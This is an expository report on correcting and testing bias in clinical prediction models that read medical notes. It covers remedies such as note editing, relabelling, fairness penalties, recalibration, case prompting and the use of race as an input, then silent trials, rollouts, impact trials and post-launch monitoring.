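Guellil and colleagues hope to link the data later within the same secure environment, subject to approval, and to release only results that do not identify anyone. One way to do this is for the data's custodians to attach the demographic details and run the auditors' code themselves, so that the auditors see only totals. Custodians usually still suppress very small counts, because a table cell with two people in it can reveal who they are. The smallest groups, for which the evidence is already weakest, would therefore be the first to be left out of the published results.

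## What can be corrected before deployment, and at what cost?

When an audit finds a gap between groups, developers can change the notes, the label, the training, the score or the prompt. They need to know the cause first, because a remedy for one cause can make another worse. Recalibrating each group to a biased label, for example, builds the bias into the scores. Most remedies also have drawbacks, such as lower overall accuracy, worse results for another group or many hours of work.

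### Changing the notes

The simplest remedy for stigmatizing language is to delete it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Echoes of Biases*, trained a model to predict death from intensive-care notes written in Boston, once on the original notes and once after removing terms on the list that Himmelstein's team published. With notes from the first 24 hours, the model trained on the original notes had an F1 score of 64.1% for White patients and 61.1% for Black patients. The model trained without the listed terms scored 63.8% and 63.7%.

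Overall F1 barely changed, but the accuracy and recall figures imply that the share of dying patients' notes that the model flagged fell from about 28% to 25%. With notes from the whole stay, that share fell from 46% to about 34%, while false alarms roughly halved. A hospital that wants to find patients at risk would probably not accept that trade.

Liu's team preferred to delete the terms only from notes by "central" clinicians, those who shared more patients with colleagues than average. In the 24-hour data, this raised F1 to 68.7% for Black patients and 64.0% for White patients. The gap of nearly 5 points now favors Black patients and is wider than the original gap, which favored White patients. The deletion is also not very selective, since 1,022 of the 1,492 clinicians counted as central.

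The word list that Liu's team used includes "refused", "narcotics" and "adherence", so deleting its terms also deletes facts about treatment. The list also misses doubt about a patient's credibility when it is expressed in ordinary words, and trained detectors perform poorly at this too. In *Identifying stigmatizing and positive/preferred language in obstetric clinical notes*, models for detecting such doubt had F1 scores of only 0.57 to 0.69.

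Developers can also delete statements of race from clinical notes. Liu's team showed why this might help by adding a sentence about race to every test note. Sensitivity fell from 46.3% to 40.6% when the sentence identified the patient as African American, and to 46.0% when it identified the patient as Caucasian. But Adam and colleagues found that models can still infer race from redacted notes.

*Mitigating Algorithmic Bias in Cancer Site Classification Models* went further and removed internal model features that helped predict both the site of a cancer and the patient's race. F1 in the three largest racial groups changed by at most 1.1 percentage points. The small change is unsurprising because the model processed pathology reports, which describe tissue and contain little about the patient's life. Nursing notes contain much more of this information, so removing such features from a model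 that reads them could reduce its performance more.

Huang and colleagues found that neutral rewriting, which is meant to keep the facts and change only the tone, worked less well than longer reasoning.

Changing how clinicians write is slower, but it is the only one of these remedies that can add missing information. Zhou and colleagues compared AI drafts with clinicians' final notes. Clinicians added a listed term to 7.8% of the sections whose drafts had none, and these sections received about three-quarters of all the added terms. Almost all additions were in the history of the illness or the assessment and plan, so a hospital could start with reminders in only those two sections. Zhou's team did not test whether reminders work.

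Improving how clinicians write notes doesn't correct the old ones, which remain in the training data. It can also disrupt a model already in use. If clinicians stop writing "noncompliant", a model that relied on the word loses a predictor, and the hospital has to audit it again.

### Choosing another label

Predicting an outcome that the records capture more evenly across groups can help more than any change to the model. The best-known example is the cost algorithm, where changing the predicted outcome removed most of the measured bias. *Evaluation and Mitigation of Racial Bias in Clinical Machine Learning Models*, a scoping review, attributes this success to checking calibration against several candidate labels. Developers can do the same with a text-based model by comparing its scores with deaths, readmissions and later diagnoses in each group.

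The drawback of a new label is that the model may predict a different outcome. Hospitals record deaths on their wards more completely than readmissions, but a model that predicts death won't necessarily find the patients who would benefit from a phone call after discharge. Adding insurance claims to the readmission label keeps the outcome the same and captures returns to other hospitals, but it misses patients without insurance.

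Developers could instead estimate how many cases the records miss and adjust for them, but this takes a lot of chart review. In the earlier example, the records showed the outcome in 100 of group B's 1,000 patients, and reviewers found eight more cases in 100 of the remaining charts. That suggests a true rate of about 17%, but with a sample this small, the rate could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 24%.

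### Changing the training

Reweighting makes errors on a small group count for more during training. If a group makes up 3% of patients and each of them counts five times, the group has about 13% of the total weight. This pushes the model to learn how clinicians write about these patients, but it also learns more from the quirks of a few records.

A related method trains the model to do well on whichever group it currently serves worst. *Case Prompting to Mitigate Large Language Model Bias for ICU Mortality Prediction* (Zhang, Long and colleagues, 2025) cites FAST-CAD, a stroke diagnosis system that combines this method with training to keep demographic information out of the model's internal representation. FAST-CAD reached an AUC of 0.912 and reduced gaps between groups by 62%, but results from a diagnostic task may not carry over to predictions from notes.

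Developers can also add a fairness penalty to the quantity that training minimizes. A penalty based on equalized odds, the requirement that sensitivity and false-positive rates match across groups, looks like this:

Loss = prediction error + λ × (gap in sensitivity + gap in false-positive rate)

The developer chooses λ, the weight on the fairness penalty. If λ is zero, the model is trained only for accuracy. If it is very large, the model can do best in training by flagging nobody, because every group then has a sensitivity of zero and no false positives. This is most likely for rare outcomes, where flagging nobody is also fairly accurate.

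### The Toronto study

Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues tested a penalty of this kind on clinical notes in Toronto (*Integration of fairness-awareness into clinical language processing models*, *Communications Medicine*, February 2026). The models' task was to identify a patient's race from the notes, according to UHN Research's *Building Fairer AI for Health Care*. Race is often missing from health records, and without it nobody can compare a model's results between racial groups.

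The team compared several transformers, the design behind most current language models, with a hierarchical convolutional neural network. The transformers processed each record as one continuous text, while the hierarchical model kept sentences grouped into notes and notes into visits. The hierarchical model was more accurate than the transformers, and its errors were spread more evenly across racial groups. Some of the other models tended to predict the most common group.

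According to *Why fairness in clinical language models is an alignment problem*, an account by a member of the team, the penalty substantially narrowed the gaps in some transformers, especially those with severe gaps at the start. In others it lowered accuracy or made the model's behavior unstable. Even where the main gaps narrowed, differences remained between combinations of race, sex and age. The imbalance in group sizes did not fully explain these differences, which varied with what clinicians recorded, how explicitly, and about whom.

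Neither account gives figures for these effects, so it is hard to say whether the gains were worth the losses. Extracting race is also a different task from predicting an outcome, but the finding about documentation probably applies to prognostic models too, since a penalty can redistribute errors but can't add information that a clinician left out.

In the earlier example of the unrecorded warning sign, the model flagged 60 of the 100 patients who died in group A and 30 of the 100 who died in group B. To reach equal sensitivity by finding another 30 deaths in group B, it would have to flag about 386 of the 900 patients whose notes don't mention the sign, almost at random. More than nine in ten of those 386 would survive.

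### When extra text helps

Notes do not always widen gaps between groups. In *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction*, Lee, Nwankwo and Zhou (2026) worked with a nonprofit that helps people living on the streets. They predicted the best housing placement that each of 471 clients would reach, from remaining on the streets to permanent supportive housing. For each kind of placement, they measured fairness as the difference between each race or gender group's true positive rate and the overall rate.

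Without text from the outreach workers' notes, a fine-tuned Llama model with 70 billion parameters was right for 70.2% of clients, with an average gap of 7.1 percentage points. Adding AI-written summaries of the notes reduced accuracy to 68.6%, the average gap to 2.1 points, and the largest gap from 20.9 points to 9.7. The researchers concluded that the text added no bias beyond what was already in the structured data.

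The evidence is thin. The test set was 15% of clients, about 71 people, so the loss of accuracy amounts to about one more wrong prediction. In models prompted without fine-tuning, the summaries raised accuracy but widened the average gap from 2.8 to 4.4 points in the smaller model and from 1.2 to 3.9 in the larger. The notes were also short and heavily redacted, unlike most hospital notes.

Instructing the fine-tuned model to pay attention to a client's previous housing placement left accuracy at 68.6% but raised the largest gap from 9.7 to 47 points. Adding copies or variants of women's records, to offset a ratio of four men to one woman, did not consistently improve accuracy or fairness.

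### Correcting the scores

Developers can also adjust a model's output without changing the model. Suppose a model predicts an average risk of 10% for group B, but 15% of the group has the outcome. Multiplying the odds for everyone in the group by about 1.6 turns a prediction of 10% into 15% and one of 20% into 28%. The order of patients within the group stays the same, so this improves calibration but not the group's AUC. Adjusting each group separately matters because the single recalibration in the delayed-discharge study widened the differences between groups.

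Setting a separate threshold for each group can have the same effect as recalibration. If the hospital flags patients above 15% and recalibration raises group B's 10% scores to 15%, flagging group B above 10% on the old scores selects exactly the same patients, though the law may treat the two methods differently. Separate thresholds can also narrow gaps in error rates, as they did in the detector of stigmatizing language that Xue's team tested.

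When a hospital can call only a fixed number of patients, lowering the threshold for one group means fewer calls to another. In the worked example of 1,000 discharges, the model flags 200 patients and finds three of the ten readmissions among the 100 who speak little English. Suppose a lower threshold for this group flags 15 more of them, including three who will be readmitted. To keep to 200 calls, the hospital drops the 15 lowest-scoring flagged patients among the other 900, and two of those 15 will be readmitted. Sensitivity rises from 30% to 60% in the small group and falls from 74% to 72% in the large one, and the calls reach 71 readmitted patients instead of 70.

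The hospital finds more readmissions in total only because the scores had understated the small group's risk. If the scores had been accurate, the patients it added would have been at lower risk than those it dropped, and it would have found fewer readmissions. It might still accept finding fewer in exchange for a fairer distribution.

Both methods require the hospital to know each patient's group when the model runs. The race on file is often wrong, and a patient with a wrong entry gets another group's correction.

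### Correcting the prompt

Hospitals that use a general-purpose model without retraining it can change the prompt. Zhang and colleagues tested one such change, called case prompting, on the open-weight model Qwen3-32B. The model predicted whether intensive-care patients in Boston would die in hospital, using structured data from the first day rather than notes.

The team first collected predictions that the model had got wrong for past patients. GPT-4 compared each case with a copy that differed in one demographic detail and judged whether bias had caused the error. For each new patient, the software finds the most similar of these cases and adds it to the prompt, with the true outcome and the type of bias.

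Case prompting raised the AUC from 0.806 to 0.873. Simpler prompts lowered it, to 0.791 with an instruction to ignore age, sex and ethnicity, and to 0.785 when the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning.

The method also narrowed most of the reported gaps between groups. Zhang's team defines its fairness measure as a difference in the share of deaths missed, but the reported values match differences in false-positive rates.

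| Group | False-positive rate, basic prompt | With case prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 30.6% | 25.9% |
| Women | 22.3% | 25.6% |
| White | 25.1% | 25.3% |
| Black | 19.3% | 24.8% |
| Asian | 24.3% | 22.2% |
| Aged 18–59 | 14.3% | 17.0% |
| Aged 60 and over | 32.3% | 29.6% |

The gap between Black and White patients closed because false alarms became more common for Black patients. That may be acceptable because overall sensitivity rose from 72.5% to 85.0%. However, these figures don't show whether the model now misses equal shares of deaths in each group. The gap between White and Asian patients grew from 0.8 to 3.1 points, and the age gap remained at 12.6 points. The results are also slightly inconsistent, because the overall specificity implies a false-positive rate of 23.6%, which is lower than the rate for either men or women.

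In one of the paper's examples, the model lowered a White man's predicted risk from 55% to 45%. The explanation it generated was a tendency to overestimate risk in non-White patients, which doesn't apply to him.

A conventional model trained on the same data had an AUC of 0.866, almost as high as that of case prompting, and its predicted probabilities were more accurate. Its Brier score (the average squared error, where lower is better) was 0.084, compared with 0.100 for case prompting. A hospital with enough past records to build a case library could probably train such a model instead.

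### Should race be an input?

Correcting scores by race uses race as an input, a practice medicine has been trying to end. Many older clinical formulas did this. One estimated kidney function from a blood test and multiplied the result by about 1.16 for Black patients, which made their kidneys look healthier than those of other patients with the same test result. The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025) describes how this delayed Black patients' access to transplants.

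The case for removing race corrections is that race is a crude social category and a poor guide to any individual's body, and that they can deny people care. Delco Today's *Regional Coalition of Health Systems Announces End of Race Adjustments* (2024) reports that 63 Philadelphia-area patients affected by the change in the kidney formula received a transplant in 2023.

Removing race from a model can worsen its calibration within racial groups. Suppose that, among patients with the same test results, a fifth belong to a group whose true risk is 18% and the rest have a risk of 10%. A model without race predicts 11.6% for all of them. At a threshold of 15%, it flags nobody, although treatment would be worthwhile for the higher-risk group. In the UK Biobank diabetes example, leaving out ethnicity cut the Asian group's gain from the lifestyle program by more than half.

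The Digital Medicine Society (DiMe) argues that individualized care should rely on specific, evidence-based factors rather than broad racial categories. This works when such factors exist. For example, the urinary infection calculator that Anderson and colleagues studied lost almost no expected utility when other predictors replaced race. When nothing in the record can stand in for race, removing it meaningfully reduces expected utility.

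The effect of removing a race adjustment also depends on the adjustment's direction. According to KFF's *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making*, a widely used heart-risk calculator estimates a higher risk for Black patients than for others with the same risk factors, which may lead doctors to prescribe them more statins. Removing that adjustment would mean fewer prescriptions, which is good or bad depending on whether the higher estimate was right.

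Including race as an input makes a model more accurate if a group's higher recorded risk reflects more illness, but it helps the model reproduce unequal recording or treatment if those caused the difference. The cost algorithm would probably have been worse with race as an input, because Black patients' recorded costs understated their needs. Race is therefore safest as an input when developers have checked the label in each group.

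Brown University's *Study shows a small change in dialysis mortality calculations* (2026) describes how removing race and ethnicity data changed the mortality ratings of dialysis centers, rather than predictions for individual patients. In July 2025, Medicare, the US health insurance program mainly for older people, stopped collecting these data on the form that starts dialysis care. Researchers recalculated the ratings of 6,895 centers without the data. Among the centers with the highest proportions of Black patients, 27% moved to a better category. About 15% of the centers that serve fewer disadvantaged patients moved to a worse one.

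Removing race nearly eliminated the gap in ratings between centers with more and fewer disadvantaged patients, although no center's care had changed. The smaller gap doesn't show that the new ratings are more accurate.

By late 2026, clinical practice was moving toward removing race from its tools, though unevenly. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), published in November, describes a growing number of specialties and institutions that have given up race-based tools. McGovern's *From Equation to Equity* (2026) reports that adoption of the 2021 race-free kidney equation has varied among health systems. In June, the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organizations were still calling for a nationwide switch to race-free estimates in medication decisions.

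Leaving out the race field is much less effective for a model that processes notes than for a formula, because the text still contains information about race. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* draws the same conclusion from medical images, from which models can infer race with high accuracy. A hospital can reasonably keep race out of the model's inputs, but it needs to keep recording race to check how the model treats each group.

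### When to narrow the use, or not deploy

Recalibration can correct scores that are too low or too high for a group, but it can't help if the model ranks the group's patients little better than chance. If the ranking is still that poor after developers add other data, such as laboratory results, the hospital should not use the model for that group and should select that group's patients for the service another way.

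A large performance gap between groups is not enough reason to exclude a group from the model. The readmission model misses most readmissions among patients who speak little English, but its net benefit for them is still positive, whereas calling all or none of them would have a net benefit of zero. Withdrawing the model would leave these patients worse off unless the hospital had a better alternative. It might be fairer to keep using the model and give the group extra calls.

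The hospital can also limit what a flag may lead to. A score that is uncertain for a small group may be good enough to prompt a phone call, but not to support a decision to limit treatment. The hospital can also leave notes below a certain length unscored, or use the model only in departments where auditors have tested it. Each restriction leaves some patients without the model's help, so staff need to know who they are and what to do for them.

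Some findings are reasons not to deploy the model at all:

- The label is probably wrong more often for one group, and nobody can check it.
- The score will decide who is denied care, and the denial itself makes the predicted outcome more likely.
- A model that uses only structured data does about as well with smaller gaps.
- The hospital cannot test the model by group.

Privacy rules prevented Guellil and colleagues from evaluating fairness with their Scottish discharge summaries. They say a future evaluation should cover factors including age, ethnicity, deprivation, disability, the need for an interpreter and whether the patient lives in a care home. Until someone can do that evaluation, a tool like theirs is better suited to research than to decisions about patients.

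## How is a model tested on current patients before clinicians rely on it?

An audit of past records tests a model on patients whose outcomes are already known, but it can't show how well the model will work with the notes available while a patient is still in the hospital, or how staff will use its scores. Hospitals can test these in stages. In a silent trial, the model scores current patients, but the people treating them don't see the scores. In a supervised rollout, a small team uses the scores while others check them. An impact trial then compares care or outcomes with and without the scores.

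A hospital can decide in advance what it will measure in each group, who will review the results and what would stop the process:

| Stage | Measured in each group | Reviewers | Reasons to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Patients with no score, flag rate, calibration, sensitivity | Statistician, ward clinicians, ethics board | Live results fall short of the audit, or a group breaches a preset limit |
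| Supervised rollout | Time to follow-up, overrides, errors in the output | Clinical lead and patient-safety staff, weekly | Harmful advice, ignored alerts, or follow-up that reaches one group less often |
| Impact trial | Care received, outcomes, serious harm | Independent safety board | More deaths or serious harm, overall or in one group |

### What past records can't show

Past records can still contain clues to the outcome after discharge summaries are removed. *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (2026) warns that notes can implicitly contain later decisions, care plans and the expected time of discharge. If a note mentions that the patient's daughter will collect him on Friday, a model can get his discharge date from that sentence alone. Auditors can discard notes time-stamped after the moment of prediction, but a doctor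 may open a note at 8 a.m. and finish it at 4 p.m., and the record may keep only the earlier time. Such delays can also differ between groups. If notes about patients who need an interpreter take longer to finish, the live model will score those patients on less text, and an audit of finished notes will miss this difference.

Notes also change over time, for example as copied text and AI drafts become more common, and a model can fail when its input changes. *The silent trial* (2022) describes a model that detects kidney blockages in infants from medical images. Its AUC was 0.90 in development and 0.50 on current patients. The team found that the infants' ages, the affected side and the image format differed from those in the development data. After corrections, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of current patients. A new note template could cause a similar drop in a text-based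 model's performance.

A result from one hospital may not hold at another. Liu, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *A real-world feasibility evaluation of LLM-based clinical prediction*, used language models to predict which patients sent home from the emergency department would return and be admitted within nine days. At Weill Cornell Medicine in New York, the best language model had an AUC of 0.746, compared with 0.723 for the best conventional model. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, a simple regression on structured data did slightly better than the best language model, with an AUC of 0.799 compared with 0.789. The team suggests that Vanderbilt's structured data already held most of the useful information.

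In that study, the language model summarized each case before predicting. About 24% of the summaries written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash contained at least one clinical fact that the record didn't support. The researchers used past visits, so their results don't show whether a busy doctor would notice the unsupported facts.

How clinicians will respond to the model is also unknown. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* points out that even an unbiased model can lead to unequal care if staff react to its output differently for different patients. Suppose two groups each have 100 patients who will be readmitted, and the model flags 70 in each group. If nurses call 90% of the flagged patients in group A and 60% in group B, 63 patients in group A get a call and 42 in group B, although the model's sensitivity is the same for both groups.

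*Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates* (Viswanadham, Jones and colleagues, 2026) examined 2.8 million alerts from primary care visits at a New York health system. Clinicians acted on 14.65% of the alerts. They responded slightly less often for Black patients than for White patients, but the difference disappeared after adjusting for the specific alert and the clinician who received it.

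There was a larger difference in which alerts appeared. Relative to preventive-care alerts, Black patients received medication alerts less than half as often as White patients (relative risk ratio 0.45). These were ordinary reminders rather than risk scores from notes, and some of the gap may reflect different medical needs. The study still shows why a hospital should track who gets flagged separately from who gets help.

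### Running a silent trial

In a silent trial, nobody acts on the model's scores, so the outcomes reflect usual care. The team can therefore compare predicted and observed risks without wondering whether the model changed the outcomes.

The hospital plans the trial much as it would an audit, and also fixes the model version and the prompt. During the trial, it saves every score with the exact text that produced it. Auditors can later run the same model on the finished notes and compare the scores. If one group's scores were lower during the trial than in the rerun, information about those patients is probably reaching the record too late.

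The main review of this stage is *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, which found 75 silent trials published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported AUC, predictive values and similar measures. Far fewer checked the model's output against what clinicians established about the same patients, and those checks varied in thoroughness. There were no formal guidelines for silent trials. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes Project CANAIRI, an effort to write them. The project's leader, Melissa McCradden, wants silent trials to become mandatory.

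A silent trial needs ethical review even though it changes nobody's care. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (2026) describes a US version of this stage in which an ethics board reviews the plan, and researchers must compare subgroups and stress-test the model on unusual input before the next stage. For a text-based model, that input might be a two-line note, a note in Spanish, or a note with another patient's text pasted into it. The plan should also cover what happens if the model predicts a very high risk for a patient whom ward staff consider stable. One option is for a clinician outside the care team to review the most extreme scores, though any intervention that follows means the trial has affected care.

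*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) reports the results of a prospective test by patient group. Recorded sepsis was more common among older, male, White and non-Hispanic patients. The model's performance closely followed each group's recorded sepsis rate, and no age, sex, racial or ethnic group departed much from this pattern. This is reassuring only if label bias has not made the recorded rates too low in some groups.

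Teams also need to choose carefully how much a model's performance may differ between groups. In *Fairness in Predicting Cancer Mortality Across Racial Subgroups* (2024), researchers decided before deployment that the ratio of each fairness measure between two racial groups had to fall between 0.80 and 1.25. Their model passed every comparison. But a model with a sensitivity of 75% in one group and 61% in another would also pass, since 61/75 is 0.81. The team accepted false positives because a flag led only to a conversation about the patient's goals. A hospital that uses flags differently would need a tighter limit.

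### How long a small group takes

Suppose a hospital admits 10,000 patients a year, a subgroup makes up 8% of them, and 10% of patients have the outcome. The subgroup then has 800 admissions and 80 events a year, so collecting 200 events takes two and a half years. The table shows how precisely the hospital could measure the model's sensitivity in the subgroup as events accumulate, if the true sensitivity were 75%.

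| Length of silent trial | Subgroup admissions | Events | Likely range of measured sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 200 | 20 | 56–94% |
| 1 year | 800 | 80 | 66–84% |
| 2.5 years | 2,000 | 200 | 69–81% |

Few hospitals will wait two and a half years to collect 200 events, and by then the notes, and probably the model, would have changed. Five similar hospitals running the same version could combine their results and reach 200 events in six months, though each would also need to check its own figures.

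A three-month trial at one hospital is still useful because several checks don't depend on how many patients have the predicted outcome. With 200 subgroup admissions, the team can estimate what share of patients had no note for the model to score when it ran, how long the notes were, and how often the model flagged someone. If 5% of other patients have no score and the true rate in the subgroup is 20%, about 40 of the 200 would lack one, far more than chance would explain.

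Calibration falls between the two. If the model predicts an average risk of 10% for those 200 patients, the expected number of events is 20, and a count from about 12 to 28 would be compatible with good calibration. A three-month trial could therefore show that the model understates the group's risk by half, but not by a fifth.

### A small supervised rollout

In the next stage, clinicians on perhaps one or two wards see the scores. The hospital keeps its existing safeguards, so staff never skip a check because of a low score. The aim is to find errors and awkward workflows while few patients are exposed. The rollout is too small to show that outcomes improve.

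Testing a model on current patients requires people to read its output. In a Kenyan trial of a language model that advises clinicians, physicians reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with a red alert, the most serious level (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). They rated 91.8% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. A rollout team could have physicians review every flag in the first weeks, and a sample from each subgroup after that.

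The team also measures how often flagged patients in each group receive care. In the example hospital, a model that flags a fifth of patients would flag 160 people in the subgroup each year. If nurses reach 80% of flagged patients in one group and 60% in another, about 80 flagged patients from each group give a good chance of detecting the difference. The subgroup would reach that number in six months, whereas detecting a difference in readmissions would take years.

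Stopping rules at this stage can't depend on a statistically significant rise in harm, because a few hundred patients are too few to show one reliably. Reviewers instead examine each serious event and ask whether the score contributed. A single case in which a low score led staff to delay urgent care may be enough to pause the test.

### Designing an impact trial

An accurate score may not benefit patients, because clinicians may ignore it or have no effective way to respond. An impact trial tests the score and the clinicians' response together.

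Randomizing individual patients is statistically the most efficient design. Its weakness is that a doctor who sees scores for half of her patients may start to look for the same warning signs in the other half, which shrinks the measured effect. Randomizing clinicians or whole wards reduces this problem but requires more patients, because patients who share a doctor or ward tend to have similar outcomes. The increase is called the design effect:

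Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of patients per clinician or ward, and ρ measures how similar those patients' outcomes are. Agweyu's team randomized clinicians, expected about 90 patients per clinician, and assumed a design effect of 1.5, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.006. Even that slight similarity raised the required number of patients by half.

In a staggered trial, also called a stepped-wedge trial, every ward starts without the model and switches to it on a randomly assigned date. This design suits a hospital that wants every ward to eventually use the model. The analysis has to separate the model's effect from anything else that changes over the same months, such as a flu season.

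Subgroup effects are the hardest to measure in any of these designs. Suppose a hospital expects its follow-up calls to cut readmissions from 10% to 8%. A randomized trial needs about 6,400 patients for an 80% chance of detecting that effect, or roughly eight months of admissions at the example hospital. Detecting the same effect in the subgroup that makes up 8% of patients takes 6,400 patients from that group, or eight years of admissions. Researchers can still report each group's result with a confidence interval and test whether the effect differs between groups, rather than declaring that the calls "worked" in one and "failed" in another.

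Many studies never test the model on current patients. *Artificial intelligence and digital health equity* (2026) cites a review in which only 5 of 84 studies of decision support in surgery reported any equity analysis.

### What prospective studies have found

The largest relevant trial tested CONCERN, an early warning system that uses a conventional machine-learning model rather than a language model. Nurses tend to check on a patient more often and write more when they are worried. CONCERN uses those patterns, from both structured entries and narrative notes, to rate the patient's risk of deterioration as green, yellow or red. *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) randomized 74 wards and intensive care units in four US hospitals and analyzed 60,893 hospital stays.

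Patients died in 181 of 33,024 stays with the system and 265 of 27,869 without it. After adjustment, the risk of death at any given time was 36% lower with the system (a hazard ratio of 0.644, with an interval of 0.532 to 0.778). This effect is large for a colored icon, so it needs confirmation at other hospitals. Patients moved between wards, so the team assigned each event to the unit where the patient had spent most of that 12-hour shift.

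A model that depends on how much nurses write could easily work worse for patients they write less about. *Evaluating Equity in Usage and Effectiveness of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (2025) checked for this in the trial's data. Clinicians opened the prediction's detail screen about equally often regardless of the patient's sex, race, ethnicity or primary language. The reduction in deaths was similar in most groups and significantly larger for patients whose primary language was not English, with a hazard ratio of 0.419.

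This is the best evidence so far that a tool based on documentation can help a group at risk of poorer documentation, but it has two weaknesses. Clinicians could see the colored icon without opening the details, so screen openings don't fully measure use. The comparison by group was also retrospective, and one of several such comparisons may look striking by chance.

Majid Afshar and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin tested a tool that screens hospital notes for opioid use disorder, in a study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. The tool is diagnostic rather than predictive, but it processes notes in real time. When a clinician opened the chart, an alert recommended a consultation with an addiction specialist, according to the University of Wisconsin School of Medicine and Public Health's *AI screening tool helps refer patients for opioid use disorder treatment*.

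The study covered 51,760 hospitalizations, 34% of them with the screener, which ran from March to October 2023, according to RT Magazine, a trade publication for respiratory therapists. ISSUP, a professional society for people who work on substance use, reports that about 1.5% of patients received a consultation when the screener was in use, compared with 1.3% without it. It also reports that 8% were readmitted within 30 days with the screener and 14% without it, a 47% reduction in the odds of readmission.

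The hospital turned the screener on for everyone instead of randomizing, so other changes between the two periods could explain part of the improvement. The readmission rates also appear to come only from patients who had consultations, around 260 people in the screener period (1.5% of about 17,600 hospitalizations). An 8% readmission rate in that group is about 21 readmissions.

MedPath, which reports on clinical trials, says the result held after adjustment for age, sex, race, ethnicity and insurance. Adjustment accounts for differences in who was admitted, but it doesn't show whether the tool worked equally well for Black and White patients, and 21 readmissions are too few for any analysis to show that. An audit of the tool's accuracy by race would have been feasible, and it matters because an earlier opioid classifier missed Black patients at nearly twice the rate of White patients.

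The Kenyan trial tested GPT-4o as an adviser to clinical officers, who provide much of the country's primary care after a three-year diploma. Agweyu's team randomized 103 officers and enrolled 9,691 patients in 16 clinics. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the model's help and 2.0% of patients whose officers did not. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of treatment failure were 0.77 times as high with the model, but the interval (0.55 to 1.08) includes 1, which would mean no effect. The adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics.

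The researchers found no sign that the effect varied by age, sex or time of visit, but the trial had only 196 treatment failures. Only 136 patients were over 55, and at the average rate about three of them would have had a treatment failure, so the trial provides almost no evidence about older people. The researchers estimate that detecting modest differences in rare events such as death would take more than 100,000 patients.

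Reviewers were also more likely to rate a note as comprehensive when the clinician had the model's help (odds ratio 1.68). Introducing such an assistant at a hospital changes the text that any prognostic model there receives, perhaps more for some clinics than for others.

### What clinicians need from a score

Clinicians want to know what to do about a high score. The Wisconsin alert recommended a specific referral. CONCERN drew attention to the patient but left the hospitals' procedures for deteriorating patients unchanged, which may be enough where staff already know how to respond. A readmission score has no obvious response, so the hospital has to choose one, such as a call within two days, and provide staff to make it.

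The number of alerts has to be manageable. In the New York study, clinicians saw between six and seven alerts per visit. A risk score that updates every hour can produce many more, because a patient who stays above the threshold for three days could trigger 72 alerts. Silencing repeats for eight hours would cut that to nine. The sepsis researchers calculated that this kind of silencing would substantially reduce alerts, but most of the remaining ones would still be false. CONCERN avoided interruptions by placing its icon on the patient list.

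Users also need to see the model's limits alongside the score, including the groups for which the audit was inconclusive and the notes the model can't process. Explaining a score can also create risks. *Retrieval-Augmented Multimodal Language Model with Heterogeneous Evidence Integration for Clinical Prognosis* (2026) describes a system that bases predictions partly on similar past patients. Showing those patients to justify a score might persuade a doctor, but a rare combination of findings could reveal a patient's identity. The system's developers consider clinical use premature until researchers have measured subgroup performance, tested calibration on changed data, and studied how users respond to the evidence.

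Clinicians need to be able to override the model because some of its advice is wrong. In Kenya, clinicians fully followed 19.5% of the red-alert advice that the panel reviewed, partly followed 57.3% and ignored 23.2%. The panel rated most of the advice as safe, but considered the clinician's decision to follow or reject it justified in only 28.4% of cases. The freedom to reject advice therefore protected patients from some bad advice, but probably also led clinicians to ignore good advice. If clinicians gave a one-click reason for each override, a hospital could check whether they chose "patient unreliable" or "frequent visitor" more often for one group of patients.

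### What reporting guidelines cover

Researchers have several checklists for reporting these studies, and some cover fairness more fully than others. DECIDE-AI (2022), which is for small, early studies in live care, is a good fit for the supervised rollout. Researchers who follow it describe any method they used to pursue an ethical goal such as fairness, and report when and why users departed from the system's advice.

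CONSORT-AI (2020) extends the standard checklist for randomized trials. Its added items include the algorithm version, the handling of poor or missing input, the way people used the output, and an analysis of errors. None is specifically about fairness, although the accompanying explanation encourages researchers to compare errors across subgroups. Agweyu's team followed CONSORT-AI.

TRIPOD-LLM (2025) covers studies that develop or test language models in health care, so it applies to audits and silent trials. It adapts an existing checklist for prediction models to cover details such as prompts and model versions, and it includes fairness in the interpretation of results. Reviewers use PROBAST+AI (2025) to judge how far they can trust a prediction study, based on its participants and data, predictors, outcome and analysis. A model tested on unrepresentative patients or against a faulty label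 should get a poor rating.

These documents govern what researchers disclose or how reviewers rate a study, but don't set a minimum sensitivity or a minimum number of patients per group. A team can follow the relevant checklist in full and still report that it had too few patients to compare groups.

### Monitoring after launch

A model that passes every stage of testing can still get worse after deployment. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026), a review of oversight after deployment, found repeated calls in the literature for a named owner, reporting channels and rules for retiring a model. It found little direct evidence of how organizations do any of this in practice, so monitoring plans are based mostly on reasoning.

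Problems with the input can be detected first. The example subgroup has about 67 admissions a month, enough to notice within a month or two that its notes have become much shorter or that far more of its patients have no score. Flag rates and follow-up rates by group take longer to assess. Sensitivity and calibration take the longest, because even a full year of subgroup data gives an interval of nearly 20 percentage points around sensitivity.

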